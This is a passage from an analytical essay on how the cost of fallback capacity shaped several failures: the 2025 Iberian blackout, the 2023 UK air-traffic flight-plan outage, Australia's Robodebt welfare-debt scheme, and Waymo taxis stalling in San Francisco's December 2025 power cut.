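The gas plants are still running for now. Redeia (2026), the operator's parent company, told shareholders that reinforced operation would continue until the approved measures were in place and the company could be more certain that plants were following the rules.

### The dispute over blame

The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, argues that it scheduled enough plants but that they did not meet their obligations. Red Eléctrica (2025) said that its daily calculations always assumed that every unit would meet its legal obligations. It also simulated the event with conventional plants following the voltage control rules, and in that simulation Spain stayed connected to France and synchronized with the European grid.

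The Energy Institute reported that Aelec, the association of Spain's large electricity companies, blames the grid operator for not scheduling enough plants. Aelec could cite the government's finding that the wide voltage swings from the morning onwards were signs of too little dynamic voltage control.

These accounts are easier to reconcile than the two sides suggest. In the terms of the cost test, the utilities say coverage was too small and the operator says readiness was poor, and the protection the grid received depends on coverage multiplied by readiness. Nine plants that each deliver two-thirds of what the rules require absorb about as much reactive power as six that deliver all of it, ignoring location. Either more plants or better compliance might have helped.

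The European panel found evidence against both the generators and the grid operator. Several large conventional generators reached the required reactive output less than 75% of the time, according to Power Magazine's account of the final report. But the rules didn't set how quickly a plant had to respond, and plants faced no economic consequence for falling short. The operator was relying on full compliance, but it had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power it needed and what generators were supplying, as pv magazine reported. It had also had warnings. Companies told the government's investigators that voltages had been unstable on four earlier days in 2025, the last two in the week before the blackout.

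Both sides also have an interest in their version. The simulation is the operator's own work, and the utilities own plants that underperformed and would earn more if the operator scheduled more of them. Redeia told its shareholders that the European panel had confirmed that Red Eléctrica "did not fail", which goes well beyond the findings. The panel said it was not assigning responsibility, and the causes it listed included the slow manual switching of the operator's reactors. Overall, the panel concluded in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* that many factors had interacted, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and rapid cuts in output. Damián Cortinas, the president of ENTSO-E, said at the launch that the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

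Legal responsibility for the blackout is still undecided. The CNMC, Spain's energy regulator, has opened about fifty disciplinary cases, including one against Red Eléctrica for a possible very serious breach and another against the company that runs the Almaraz and Trillo nuclear stations. According to APD's *Blackout of 28-A*, the regulator does not think the suspected breaches alone explain the blackout.

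### How far cost explains the missing plants

The gas plants were off because of cost. Electricity prices were at or below zero, so their owners had no reason to run them. The operator could have had more of them running. Owners had declared 7,400 MW of gas capacity unavailable for the day, mostly because of faults or maintenance, but the operator could have called on the remaining 17,000 MW or so with enough notice.

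Cost is a much weaker explanation for the gap on the day itself. Replacing the broken unit with a gas plant running at 200 MW for twelve hours would have cost about €400,000 at the average price paid for such power in 2025, while reinforced operation has cost over €2 million a day. One more plant might not have prevented the collapse, but €400,000 is tiny for an operator that was already spending €2 billion a year on constraints and passing the bill on to consumers. The growth of that bill did give it a reason to schedule sparingly. However, the operator says its calculations showed the schedule was sufficient, and the assumption of full compliance is enough to explain that mistake.

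Cost is an even weaker explanation for why renewable plants did not help control voltage. Many already had the equipment, and using it would probably have been far cheaper than running gas plants. Spain did not use it because its rules still treated wind and solar farms as minor producers whose effect on voltage could be fixed in advance, long after they had become the main source of power on sunny days. Money matters more in fixing the problem. Owners have to apply and qualify before their plants can provide voltage control, and most had not done so by July 2026, a month after the higher payment began.

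## The UK air traffic failure of August 2023: an identical spare and a slow manual method

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday in England and Wales, a single flight plan shut down the computer system that prepares flight plans for British air traffic controllers. Its spare failed within seconds. The manual fallback worked all day but could handle less than a tenth of the normal load. The disruption affected over 700,000 passengers.

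The causes are much less disputed than in the Spanish case. NATS, the company that controls air traffic over the UK, investigated its own failure. Its regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), appointed an independent panel, whose findings the CAA published as *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). The panel asked NATS what better cover would have cost, so we can apply the cost test using real figures.

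### From flight plan to controller

An airline that wants to fly through controlled airspace must first file a flight plan, which gives the type of aircraft, its speed and its route. The route is partly a list of waypoints, which are named positions. Most waypoint codes have five letters, but some older ones have three. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, converts the plan to a European format, adds more waypoints along the route and sends the result to each country that needs it.

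In the UK, the flight plan passes through a message switch to a system called FPRSA-R at NATS's centre in Swanwick, Hampshire. FPRSA-R works out which part of the route lies in UK airspace and sends the details to another system, NAS, which displays them to the right controllers at the right time. According to NATS, staff did most of this translation by hand in the late 1990s. Software took over most of it in 2004, and FPRSA-R replaced that software in September 2018. By August 2023, FPRSA-R had processed over 15 million plans without causing a delay.

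### One plan, two shutdowns

At 8:32 in the morning FPRSA-R received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan complied fully with international rules. The software then went through these steps:

1. It looked for the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and found a waypoint called APSOV.
2. It looked for the exit point. The first two candidates were waypoints that Eurocontrol had added. Neither was in the airline's original plan, so the software rejected both.
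3. It tried the next candidate, Deauville in northern France, which has the code DVL. The original plan did contain a DVL, so the software accepted it.
4. That DVL was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code. The software now had a flight that left UK airspace long before entering it.

FPRSA-R could not resolve this, so it disconnected from NAS to keep bad data away from controllers and went into maintenance mode. The spare took over, received the same plan, went through the same steps and shut down too. All this took about 20 seconds.

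By one estimate, over 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another, but duplicate codes alone don't cause such a failure. According to NATS, six conditions all had to hold, including that one of the two waypoints lay near the point where the flight left UK airspace and that the airline's plan omitted the true exit point. The same flight had operated before, but its exact route varied from day to day and had never met all six.

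The failure was still preventable. NATS had given the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, a design document that covered duplicate waypoints, but the programmers left that logic out. In June 2024 NATS discovered that a separate check was also missing. The 2018 version of the software had included this check, which would have identified the plan as invalid and passed it to a person while the software continued processing other plans. Comsoft omitted it when rewriting the software in 2021 to handle a change to the upper airspace controlled from Prestwick, in Scotland.

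### Why the spare had the same software

The two copies of FPRSA-R had separate power supplies, data feeds and rooms, but they ran the same software on the same hardware. As with Ariane 5, the same software fault could therefore stop both, which is called a common-cause failure. NATS and Comsoft told the CAA's panel that the spare was mainly there for hardware faults. Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the designers should have kept the spare from receiving a flight plan that had just stopped the primary.

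NATS said the main obstacle to using different software in the spare was the cost of developing it, integrating it and proving it safe. It does pay for different software in its radio and radar systems, where a failure could endanger aircraft. Neither company knew of any air traffic service that does so for flight plans. Leaving the 2018 version on the spare might have been cheaper, and that version would have kept working. But NATS rewrote the software in 2021 because the airspace was changing, and it would have had to adapt the old version to the new airspace too.

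The panel thought the system should have set the one bad plan aside. NATS replied that the software could not tell whether the problem affected one plan or many, so the safest response was to stop and call an engineer. Comsoft added that the system must not lose any message, because later messages can update earlier ones. The panel was not persuaded. NATS found in June 2024 that the 2018 version would have set the plan aside, which it had described as impractical, and this weakens its defence considerably.

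### Sixty plans an hour

With both copies down, staff typed plans directly into NAS. Swanwick had seven terminals for this, enough to correct the few plans that the software normally rejects. NATS's other centre, at Prestwick, had terminals too, but NATS had not trained the staff there to enter whole plans. Manual entry could handle about 60 plans an hour, while FPRSA-R handles 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour and about 900 at peak. At 800 plans an hour, the fallback's coverage was therefore

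60 / 800 = 7.5%

At the peak rate it was 6.7%.

NAS always holds the next four hours of flight data, so controllers could work normally at first. However, stored data goes out of date as aircraft change speed, route or height, and staff had to type in every change. NATS told the panel that with its existing staff it would have to restrict traffic after about two hours, however much data it stored. On the day, the stored data bought about two and a half hours before the first limits took effect:

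| From | Flights allowed per hour | Approximate share of expected demand |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 360 | 75% |
| 12:30 | 60 | 13% |
| 13:00 | 30 | 6% |

The shares in the table are based on NATS's estimate that 360 flights an hour was about 75% of demand. The stored data ran out at 12:32. The final limit was close to the coverage calculated from the typing rate.

More aircraft flew than these limits allowed because flights from outside Europe and its neighbours and aircraft already in the air were exempt, and staff exempted another 365 flights individually. About 75% of the day's planned flights operated. Neither investigation found any safety incident caused by the failure.

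Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03. By then airlines had cancelled many flights because NATS could not tell them how long the repair would take. At 20:30 Gatwick was still expecting four arrivals an hour instead of about twenty. The CAA estimated that cancellations affected about 300,000 passengers, delays of over three hours another 95,000, and shorter delays at least 300,000 more. The transport secretary, Mark Harper, put the number of flights at over 1,500 (*UK Civil Aviation Authority to launch independent review of NATS technical failure*, International Airport Review, 2023). Some travellers did not get home until the end of the week because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places.

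### Six hours to remove one message

NATS always has generalist engineers on site, each covering 50 to 60 systems. Specialists, who each know roughly five systems, work on site on working days but are on call at home at weekends and on public holidays. The next level of support is NATS's design experts, and the last resort is the manufacturer.

The generalists tried restarting the software at 8:59 and phoned the specialist at 9:06. He helped remotely for an hour, but he had to be on site to fully restart the hardware. Traffic delayed him, and he reached Swanwick at 11:47, three and a quarter hours after the failure. His restarts didn't work either. Staff contacted a design expert at 11:53, and the expert got Comsoft on a call at 12:39. Comsoft estimates it found the solution within 30 minutes.

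No restart could have worked, because the message switch keeps a plan at the front of its queue until FPRSA-R confirms that it has processed the plan. FPRSA-R always shut down before confirming, so it received the same plan again each time it reconnected. Staff had set up another queue to hold back new messages and believed that nothing was reaching FPRSA-R, so they ruled out a single bad plan and looked for a more complicated cause. Comsoft had built both the switch and FPRSA-R and understood how they interacted.

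If the specialist had been on site, he would have saved an hour and a half of travel but spent it on more restarts. An earlier call to Comsoft, the supplier, would probably have helped more. Automatic processing returned 1 hour 48 minutes after NATS actually called. If NATS had called at 9:30 and the repair had taken as long, processing would have resumed at about 11:20, with more than an hour of stored data left and only the mildest traffic limits in force. The call would have cost almost nothing, but NATS's procedures set few time limits for asking for more help. NATS accepts that contacting Comsoft earlier would most likely have shortened the failure.

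### What better cover would have cost

The panel put the total cost of the failure at £75 million to £100 million. NATS priced two ways of doing better:

- About 200 extra staff, working round the clock in the busiest seven months, could enter enough plans by hand to provide 80% coverage, for £10.75 million a year.
- Another 102 engineers would allow it to keep specialists on site at both centres at all times, for £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year.

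Raising coverage from 7.5% to 80% would remove 78% of the shortfall. If losses fell in proportion, this would save £59 million to £78 million per failure, and the extra typists would be worth paying for if such failures happened more often than about once every five and a half to seven years. FPRSA-R had run for almost five years before this failure, which is too short a record to show whether they do. The estimate also favours hiring the typists, because it assumes that they would always be ready and accurate. NATS expected so much manual entry to produce an unacceptable number of errors, and the panel agreed that neither safety nor cost justified it. The panel's conclusion seems right, because a software change that set bad plans aside would have protected all the traffic and probably cost far less.

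NATS had much less reason than the public to pay for either option. Its penalty for the failure was about £1.8 million, while airlines lost about £65 million. To cover their cost through avoided penalties alone, the extra typists would have had to prevent about six such failures every year. Passengers could claim expenses but not the usual fixed compensation, because the CAA regarded the failure as an "extraordinary circumstance" outside the airlines' control. NATS argues that larger liabilities could discourage it from restricting traffic when safety requires it. The panel disagreed, because safety is firmly established in NATS's culture and licence. But it did not recommend making NATS pay the full cost of a failure, which would be out of proportion to its revenue and could raise charges for airlines and passengers.

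Cost helps to explain why the spare had the same software and why there were only seven terminals. It also affected where the specialist was that morning, but so did the way NATS drew up its rosters. NATS scheduled engineers around planned maintenance, not air traffic. It did no routine maintenance on public holidays, so its specialists could stay at home on what airlines and airports called one of the busiest days of the year. The missing check in the software and the late call to Comsoft had little to do with saving money.

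### Recommendations and repairs

The panel made 34 recommendations, many of them about the treatment of stranded passengers. It asked NATS to find ways to keep more airspace open during a failure, to match its engineers' rosters to demand, and to review its use of identical software and its checks on suppliers' testing. It thought a specialist on site all year might not be justified, but saw a case for one in summer. It also wanted NATS to warn airlines earlier and the whole industry to rehearse major failures regularly. A report on a NATS failure in December 2014 had already criticised the lack of joint planning.

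The CAA had not audited the upgrades to FPRSA-R, including the 2021 rewrite, because it thought they were unlikely to affect safety. That judgement proved correct, but the CAA did not normally consider how much traffic a fallback could carry when choosing what to audit, and the panel recommended that it do so. The panel also asked the CAA to strengthen NATS's financial incentives and find a way to count cancellations, because the existing targets measure minutes of delay and so leave out cancelled flights.

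NATS added a filter to the message switch straight after the failure and installed a permanent software fix on the night of 18 September 2023. It also corrected a login problem that had slowed the recovery and moved its conference calls with airlines to a better platform. In July 2024 the CAA said it would work with NATS to make sure FPRSA-R could keep running when it encountered errors that nobody had specified. The industry planned a joint rehearsal for later that year. NATS once aimed to replace the old FPRSA-R and NAS systems by 2015 but now expects to do so in 2030, by which time the staff who know how to maintain them will have retired.

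### Two American failures in November 2026

On 13 November 2026 the FAA stopped departures across the United States for about four hours, only the second national ground stop since September 2001, according to WKNO's *FAA lifts the nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (2026). A contractor, L3Harris, had been installing a router at a communications site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that the site's main fibre-optic line had an unnoticed defect and that installing the router sent excessive traffic through a backup copper line, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*. Older equipment became unstable, and the fault disrupted 17 of the country's 22 regional control centres. The backup line used a different kind of cable but led into the same network, so it spread the fault, much as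 Amazon's fallback once overloaded its database. Enough radio and radar kept working for about 3,500 aircraft to land safely. The failure contributed to more than 18,000 cancellations over three days. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, while the manufacturer says its routers "did not fail", according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers*. The FAA has suspended further installations and switched off the feature involved on more than 60 other routers.

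Nine days later Delta Air Lines lost the software that calculates whether each aircraft is within its weight limit and properly balanced. Delta turned to what it called manual workarounds, and by midday 48% of its flights were late, according to Associated Press' *Issue with automation system causes Delta flight delays in Atlanta* (2026). Ground staff counted bags by hand and prepared reports for the pilots. By 9:30 that evening Delta had cancelled about 6% of its flights and more than half had been delayed, according to Radio Generation's *Delta Air Lines resolves system glitch behind nationwide flight delays*. Most flights still went ahead, partly because Delta restored the software after several hours. When United Airlines lost its own weight-and-balance system in August 2025, it held its main flights on the ground, as Walsh reported in *United Airlines Flights Resume Following Widespread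 Tech Glitch*. Delta's manual method probably handled a larger share of normal traffic than NATS's because every departing aircraft already has pilots and a ground crew, so the number of people available to do the work rises with the number of flights, whereas NATS had seven terminals regardless of how many aircraft were coming.

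## Australia's automated welfare debts: the human check that was too expensive to keep

NATS knew within seconds that its flight plan software had stopped. Australia's software for finding overpaid welfare benefits kept running while it produced false debts, because the officials who designed the scheme had removed the step in which a person looked for evidence. The scheme, which the press called Robodebt, ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. The fallback it lacked was an official with the legal power to demand payroll records, who could settle a case when the tax data could not. (All sums in this section are in Australian dollars.)

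### The check before 2015

Australia pays unemployment benefit and other income support fortnightly, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. Employers report pay to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole year. The Department of Human Services, which ran the Centrelink benefits service, compared the tax data with the earnings people had declared. This turned up roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, according to *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. Compliance officers investigated the 20,000 or so cases that looked most suspicious, about 7% of the total. The department did not investigate the rest because of the cost and staff required.

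Officers had to find out whether a discrepancy meant that the person owed a debt. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues on the Ombudsman's staff, describes how they did it. An officer first sent the person a legal notice asking for payslips. If none came, or they didn't settle the question, the officer generally used the department's legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. The officer then typed the pay for each fortnight into a debt calculator. An officer could spread the annual total evenly over the period only after trying "every possible means" of finding the real figures. The department warned in its guidelines that averaging could make the debt too large or too small.

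### How an average creates a debt

The automated version, officially the Online Compliance Intervention, went through these steps:

1. The software compared the employer's figure with the income the person had declared to Centrelink.
2. If they differed, it sent a letter telling the person to go online and confirm or correct the employer's figure.
3. If the person entered their pay for every fortnight, the software calculated any debt from that.
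4. If the person didn't answer, left gaps or simply confirmed the annual figure, the software divided the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had reported.
5. Wherever that average was high enough to reduce the benefit for a fortnight, the software recorded an overpayment. The department then demanded the money, often with a 10% "recovery fee".

The fourth step had been the officers' last resort. It now came straight after an unanswered letter.

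Take an invented woman who earns $26,000 from July to December, or $2,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job. From January to June she earns nothing, says so, and receives benefit. Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. (The real rules are more complicated.) Her employer tells the tax office only that it paid her $26,000 that year, and she has moved house, so the letter never reaches her. The software divides $26,000 by 26 fortnights:

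| | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Real pay per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged pay per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none | $500 |
| Benefit due on her real pay | none | $500 |
| Benefit due on the average | not claimed | $50 |

These figures imply that she was overpaid $450 in each of 13 fortnights, so the department asks her for $5,850, or $6,435 with the fee, when she owes nothing. The annual total is correct, but all 26 fortnightly figures are wrong. If the employer had reported the right dates, the software would have averaged her pay over only the first half of the year and found no debt.

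Glenn investigated a very similar complaint. A woman he calls Ms H left a job in November 2010, moved and claimed benefit. The tax data showed her working there for the whole financial year, and the software produced a debt of $5,874.53. The business had changed owners several times, and she couldn't get payslips from it. When she asked whether Centrelink could contact the employer, staff told her this was her responsibility. The debt eventually fell to zero.

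Averaging could also understate what a recipient owed. The department told the Ombudsman that it had not modelled how many debts would be too high and how many too low.

### Why the savings depended on not asking employers

The department still had the power to demand payroll records but decided not to use it. Glenn lists this decision first among the scheme's main efficiencies, and Meers and colleagues call it "fundamental to the efficiency and scale of the system", because officers no longer had to obtain fortnightly pay figures themselves.

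A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, examined the scheme and reported in July 2023. According to its overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Human Services took the idea to ministers in February 2015, soon after a government that had made cutting debt a priority came to power. The scheme became the largest part of a budget package that was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years. The department planned 866,857 reviews of the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13 and expected gross savings of $1.1 billion from them, or about $1,270 per review. To reach that total, it wanted most reviews to run from start to finish without an officer. It left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

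In the department's 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. In extracts published as Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the Commission concluded from those results that 60% of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. The department expected to carry out 783,000 reviews in 2016–17. If 60% of them had needed an officer to find the evidence, officers would have had about 470,000 cases a year, over twenty times the number they had been handling.

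The human check was too expensive for a scheme of this size. The department's own forecast suggested it could afford some manual checking, but the forecast was unsound. At $1,270 in gross savings per review, with three in five reviews needing an officer, the department could have spent up to about $2,100 on each manual check before using up the savings, enough for many letters to employers. But officers had already been through the 20,000 most suspicious files for each of those years, and the Commission thought these had probably yielded most of the money. The department had also overestimated how many debts there were and how large they would be.

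The accounting made this worse. The operator of the invented port ignored losses that fell on other people, but the Australian government counted every false debt that a recipient paid as a saving. A more careful check would therefore have made the scheme look less successful.

The welfare department could also have stopped safely by not raising debts it had no evidence for. It would have failed to recover some genuine overpayments, as it already did by leaving about 280,000 discrepancies unexamined each year.

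### What happened to the savings

In September 2016 the department went from a trial of about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the cases its officers had previously investigated in a year. The letters asked about work done up to six financial years earlier, though the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. By 27 January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging, 99,404 in all.

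For six complaints, Glenn's report gives the debt before and after staff reviewed the case. Together, these debts fell by 92%, from $20,597 to $1,717. People who complain to an ombudsman are more likely than others to have a wrong debt, so these cases don't give the error rate for the whole scheme, but they do show how much a manual check could find.

Glenn was nevertheless satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. He noted that about 20% of people contacted turned out to have no debt, much the same as under the manual process. I think this comparison is weak evidence of accuracy. Officers in the manual process had usually seen payslips or payroll records before deciding that someone owed a debt, whereas the automated process also assigned debts to people who had never opened the letter.

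The Commission called the online system "an abject failure". Staff costs also returned, because the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries. The Canberra Times' *four of five robodebt reviews hit with a debt as cost revealed* reports that, while the scheme was still running, its administrators told a parliamentary inquiry it had cost $600 million and recovered $785 million from just over a million reviews. The scheme therefore cost roughly $600 per review, although the reviews were meant to be automatic.

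The government then had to give most of the money back. In 2020 it agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling $1.751 billion. A class action settled that November added $112 million in compensation, and more than half the recipients got less than $300 each, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay $475 million to settle a second claim. Before that settlement, the Commission had put the total cost of running and unwinding the scheme at $971 million and its net cost at $565 million. The minister for government services read out these figures when the Commission's report appeared (Shorten, in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*).

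The refunds could not undo the harm. The Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them. It found that these deaths may have led to internal reviews of individual cases but did not prompt either department to examine the whole scheme. Others lost work or sleep over money they did not owe. Ms C, a student in Glenn's report, wrote to a minister that she had lost her job because of the stress of a $4,386 debt and was having suicidal thoughts. Thirteen days later, the department cut the debt to $508.

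### What cost explains and what it doesn't

Cost explains why the department stopped writing to employers, left a telephone number off its letters and planned so many reviews. It doesn't explain why the scheme went ahead after lawyers had warned against it, or why it lasted more than four years.

In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be lawful because the law based benefits on actual fortnightly income. The February 2015 proposal told ministers that legislation would be needed, but the version that went to Cabinet the following month said it would not. The Cabinet version didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. Changing the law would have cost little money, but it would have meant asking Parliament to change the terms of benefits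 people had received years earlier. The Royal Commission thought this would certainly have met opposition.

Further warnings came from members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, who ruled in a number of cases that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept using averages in others. In 2018 an outside law firm produced a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, and officials never had it finalised. The scheme began to end only in 2019, after two recipients took the government to the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, agreed that an average alone could not prove a debt.

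The Ombudsman might have stopped the scheme in 2017, but Social Services misled his office about the 2014 advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading colleagues during the preparation of the Cabinet proposal and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. The commission did not refer either official for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence. It cleared four other people, including Scott Morrison, who had approved the scheme's development as social services minister and later became prime minister.

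The pursuit of savings also explains some of this. The Commission described the lengths to which public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". But by early 2017 the flaws were public, the department was hiring people to answer the telephones, and dropping the scheme would probably have been cheaper. Ministers defended it instead, partly by presenting it as a campaign against people who had cheated taxpayers. The Commission found that welfare fraud was tiny.

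More staff alone would not have fixed the scheme. From July 2015, before the software was ready, officers applied the new method by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. People who responded could at least talk to someone, but when people didn't respond, an officer averaging their income would produce the same false debt as a computer. The old process had protected recipients because officers obtained their payroll records. If officers had kept doing so, most of the false debts would never have existed, whatever Cabinet or the Ombudsman had been told, and the remaining debts would have rested on lawful evidence. Ministers probably wouldn't have approved the scheme in that form, though, because it would have been much smaller and saved much less money.

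### Changes to the rules up to 2026

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way for people to seek review and published rules and algorithms that outside experts could check. It also suggested a body to audit such systems. It said every budget proposal should state whether it needed a change in the law, and officials should document the assumptions behind any savings from compliance work. In November 2023, the government accepted all these recommendations in full or in principle, according to Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services.

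The budget changes are in place, and so are the changes meant to stop departments misleading the Ombudsman. The law on automated decisions has moved much more slowly. A public consultation ended in January 2025. On 20 July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework, but it had not yet decided which systems the rules would cover, how people would appeal or who would enforce them (*Австралия начала регулировать «цифровых чиновников»* (2026)). In early November there was still no date for a draft, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*.

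Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would require agencies to assess the risks of automated decisions and explain them to the people affected, and would generally stop agencies from automating decisions that call for discretion, according to a summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The House of Representatives was still considering it in November. It is often hard to find out whether an agency automates decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reported that the Information Commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so.

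Meanwhile, the government has been extending automation in other parts of the welfare system. A bill to reform disability insurance allows computers to make decisions that involve judgement or discretion, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned that the bill would make such decisions harder to review. It passed in August 2026 (Weisenberger, 2026, *Robodebt encore?*).

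The closest parallel to Robodebt is in care for older people. Since November 2025, assessors have had to enter details of a person's needs into a tool that sets the person's level of funding. Some people whose health had worsened asked for a reassessment and received less support. The assessors, who had met them, could not override the result. People had asked for 834 internal reviews by the time a Senate inquiry heard about the issue. Senators from several parties passed a bill to let assessors overrule the tool, but by July 2026 the lower house had not passed it.

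## Driverless taxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025: remote staff sized for normal days

Unlike the designers of Robodebt, Waymo, the leading American operator of driverless taxis, kept people available to help its software. It chose how many by forecasting how much help its cars would need. On 20 December 2025, a fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Hundreds of Waymo cars drove into streets where the traffic lights were out, and they sent more requests for help than the staff could handle. Cars stood in the road waiting for answers, and some blocked firefighters and an ambulance.

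### What a car does at a dark traffic light

When traffic lights fail, drivers should treat the junction as a four-way stop, where everyone halts and then crosses in turn. Waymo programs its cars to do the same. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement from the week of the blackout, a car may also request a "confirmation check" from a person before it crosses. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service.

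The people who answer work in remote assistance, which means that they advise the cars from a distance without driving them. A request goes through these steps:

1. The car's software sends a question, such as how to get around an obstacle.
2. Waymo's system passes it to a free agent who has trained for that kind of question.
3. The agent sends back a piece of information or a suggestion.
4. The software decides whether to use it, and the agent returns to the pool.

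Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that an agent takes seconds on average to answer, and that the software settles most questions by itself before the agent replies. Markey's office published the letter in one file with other companies' replies, the first of which is Interiano's *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (2026).

Waiting is a sensible default while answers come that quickly. A five-second pause barely delays other drivers, whereas a car that misjudges a junction may hit someone. Waiting is harder to justify when it lasts several minutes, because a taxi can stop harmlessly at the kerb but not at a junction.

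Engineers grade automated cars partly on whether they can get themselves to safety without human help. A level 4 car can, while a level 3 car needs a person ready to take over. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3.

### From the substation fire to the suspension

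The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, with about 130,000 customers affected, according to figures from the power company PG&E in Smart Cities Dive. A fire at one of the company's substations caused it. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, and just over 800 of them entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

For some time the cars coped. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that they treated the dark junctions as four-way stops and carried on, The Voice of San Francisco reported. As the blackout continued into the evening, more cars asked for confirmation, answers took longer and cars stayed where they were. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they also made 1,593 stoppages, or about two for each car that entered the area. These were stops of two minutes or more, according to KQED's *Is Waymo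 Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). (Some accounts speak of more than 1,500 stalled cars, which seems to confuse stoppages with vehicles.)

Mission Local (2025) described groups of up to five Waymos stalled at street corners with their hazard lights on. A little after 7 p.m., about six hours after the outage began, Waymo announced that it was suspending service. Mayor Daniel Lurie had phoned its chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road. Waymo had the cars pull over, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Its roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and first responders had to move two more by hand. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

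The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, says at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. There may have been more cases, because SFMTA, the city's transport agency, told the state regulator that San Francisco's records could not fully show the effect on emergency response.

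Waymo was one of several causes of the gridlock. Dark traffic signals slowed everyone, and the city's rail services had to run fewer trains. But many of the Waymos were waiting for remote staff to make a decision, whereas a human driver who hesitates at a junction eventually goes.

### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. The 70 include a team that deals with collisions, police and towing, so fewer were available for ordinary questions, though some of the 3,000 cars would also have been parked or charging.

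All the cities share one pool of agents. This saves money as long as the other cities are quiet when one has trouble, and it should have helped in December, when Los Angeles and Phoenix still had power. But San Francisco had roughly two-fifths of Waymo's fleet of about 2,500 cars at the time, so a blackout there could increase requests for help from a large part of the fleet. NIST's warning about shared standby sites applies here too.

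Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that it tracks requests for help from its cars by city and time of day and combines this data with forecasts of trips and mileage "to ensure adequate staffing". It would not say how often it receives these requests, and neither would the six other companies Markey questioned, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. At the March hearing Waymo also declined to give the ratio of agents to cars, although it had already published both totals. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, told KQED that the company's support was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

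### How a queue stops a fleet

The numbers in this example are invented because Waymo keeps its request rates secret. In a blackout, 800 cars each send one request for every 10 minutes of driving and then wait for the answer. Ten agents each answer one request every 30 seconds.

If no car ever had to wait, the fleet would send 4,800 requests an hour. The agents can answer only 1,200. The queue therefore grows until the cars spend so much of their time waiting that they send just 1,200 an hour between them. Each car then gets an answer once every

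800 / 1,200 hours = 40 minutes

Each car drives for 10 of those 40 minutes and waits for the other 30, so at any moment 600 cars, three-quarters of the fleet, are standing still. On a normal day the same fleet sends 200 requests an hour, which keep fewer than two of the ten agents busy. A manager who looked only at normal days would think the team was six times as large as it needed to be.

The number of cars moving depends on how many requests the agents can answer and how often each car asks for help, not on the size of the fleet. If each car needs an answer every ten minutes, agents who answer 1,200 requests an hour can keep 200 cars moving. If the company had sent 1,600 cars into the blackout, about 200 would still have been moving and the other 1,400 would have been stopped in the way.

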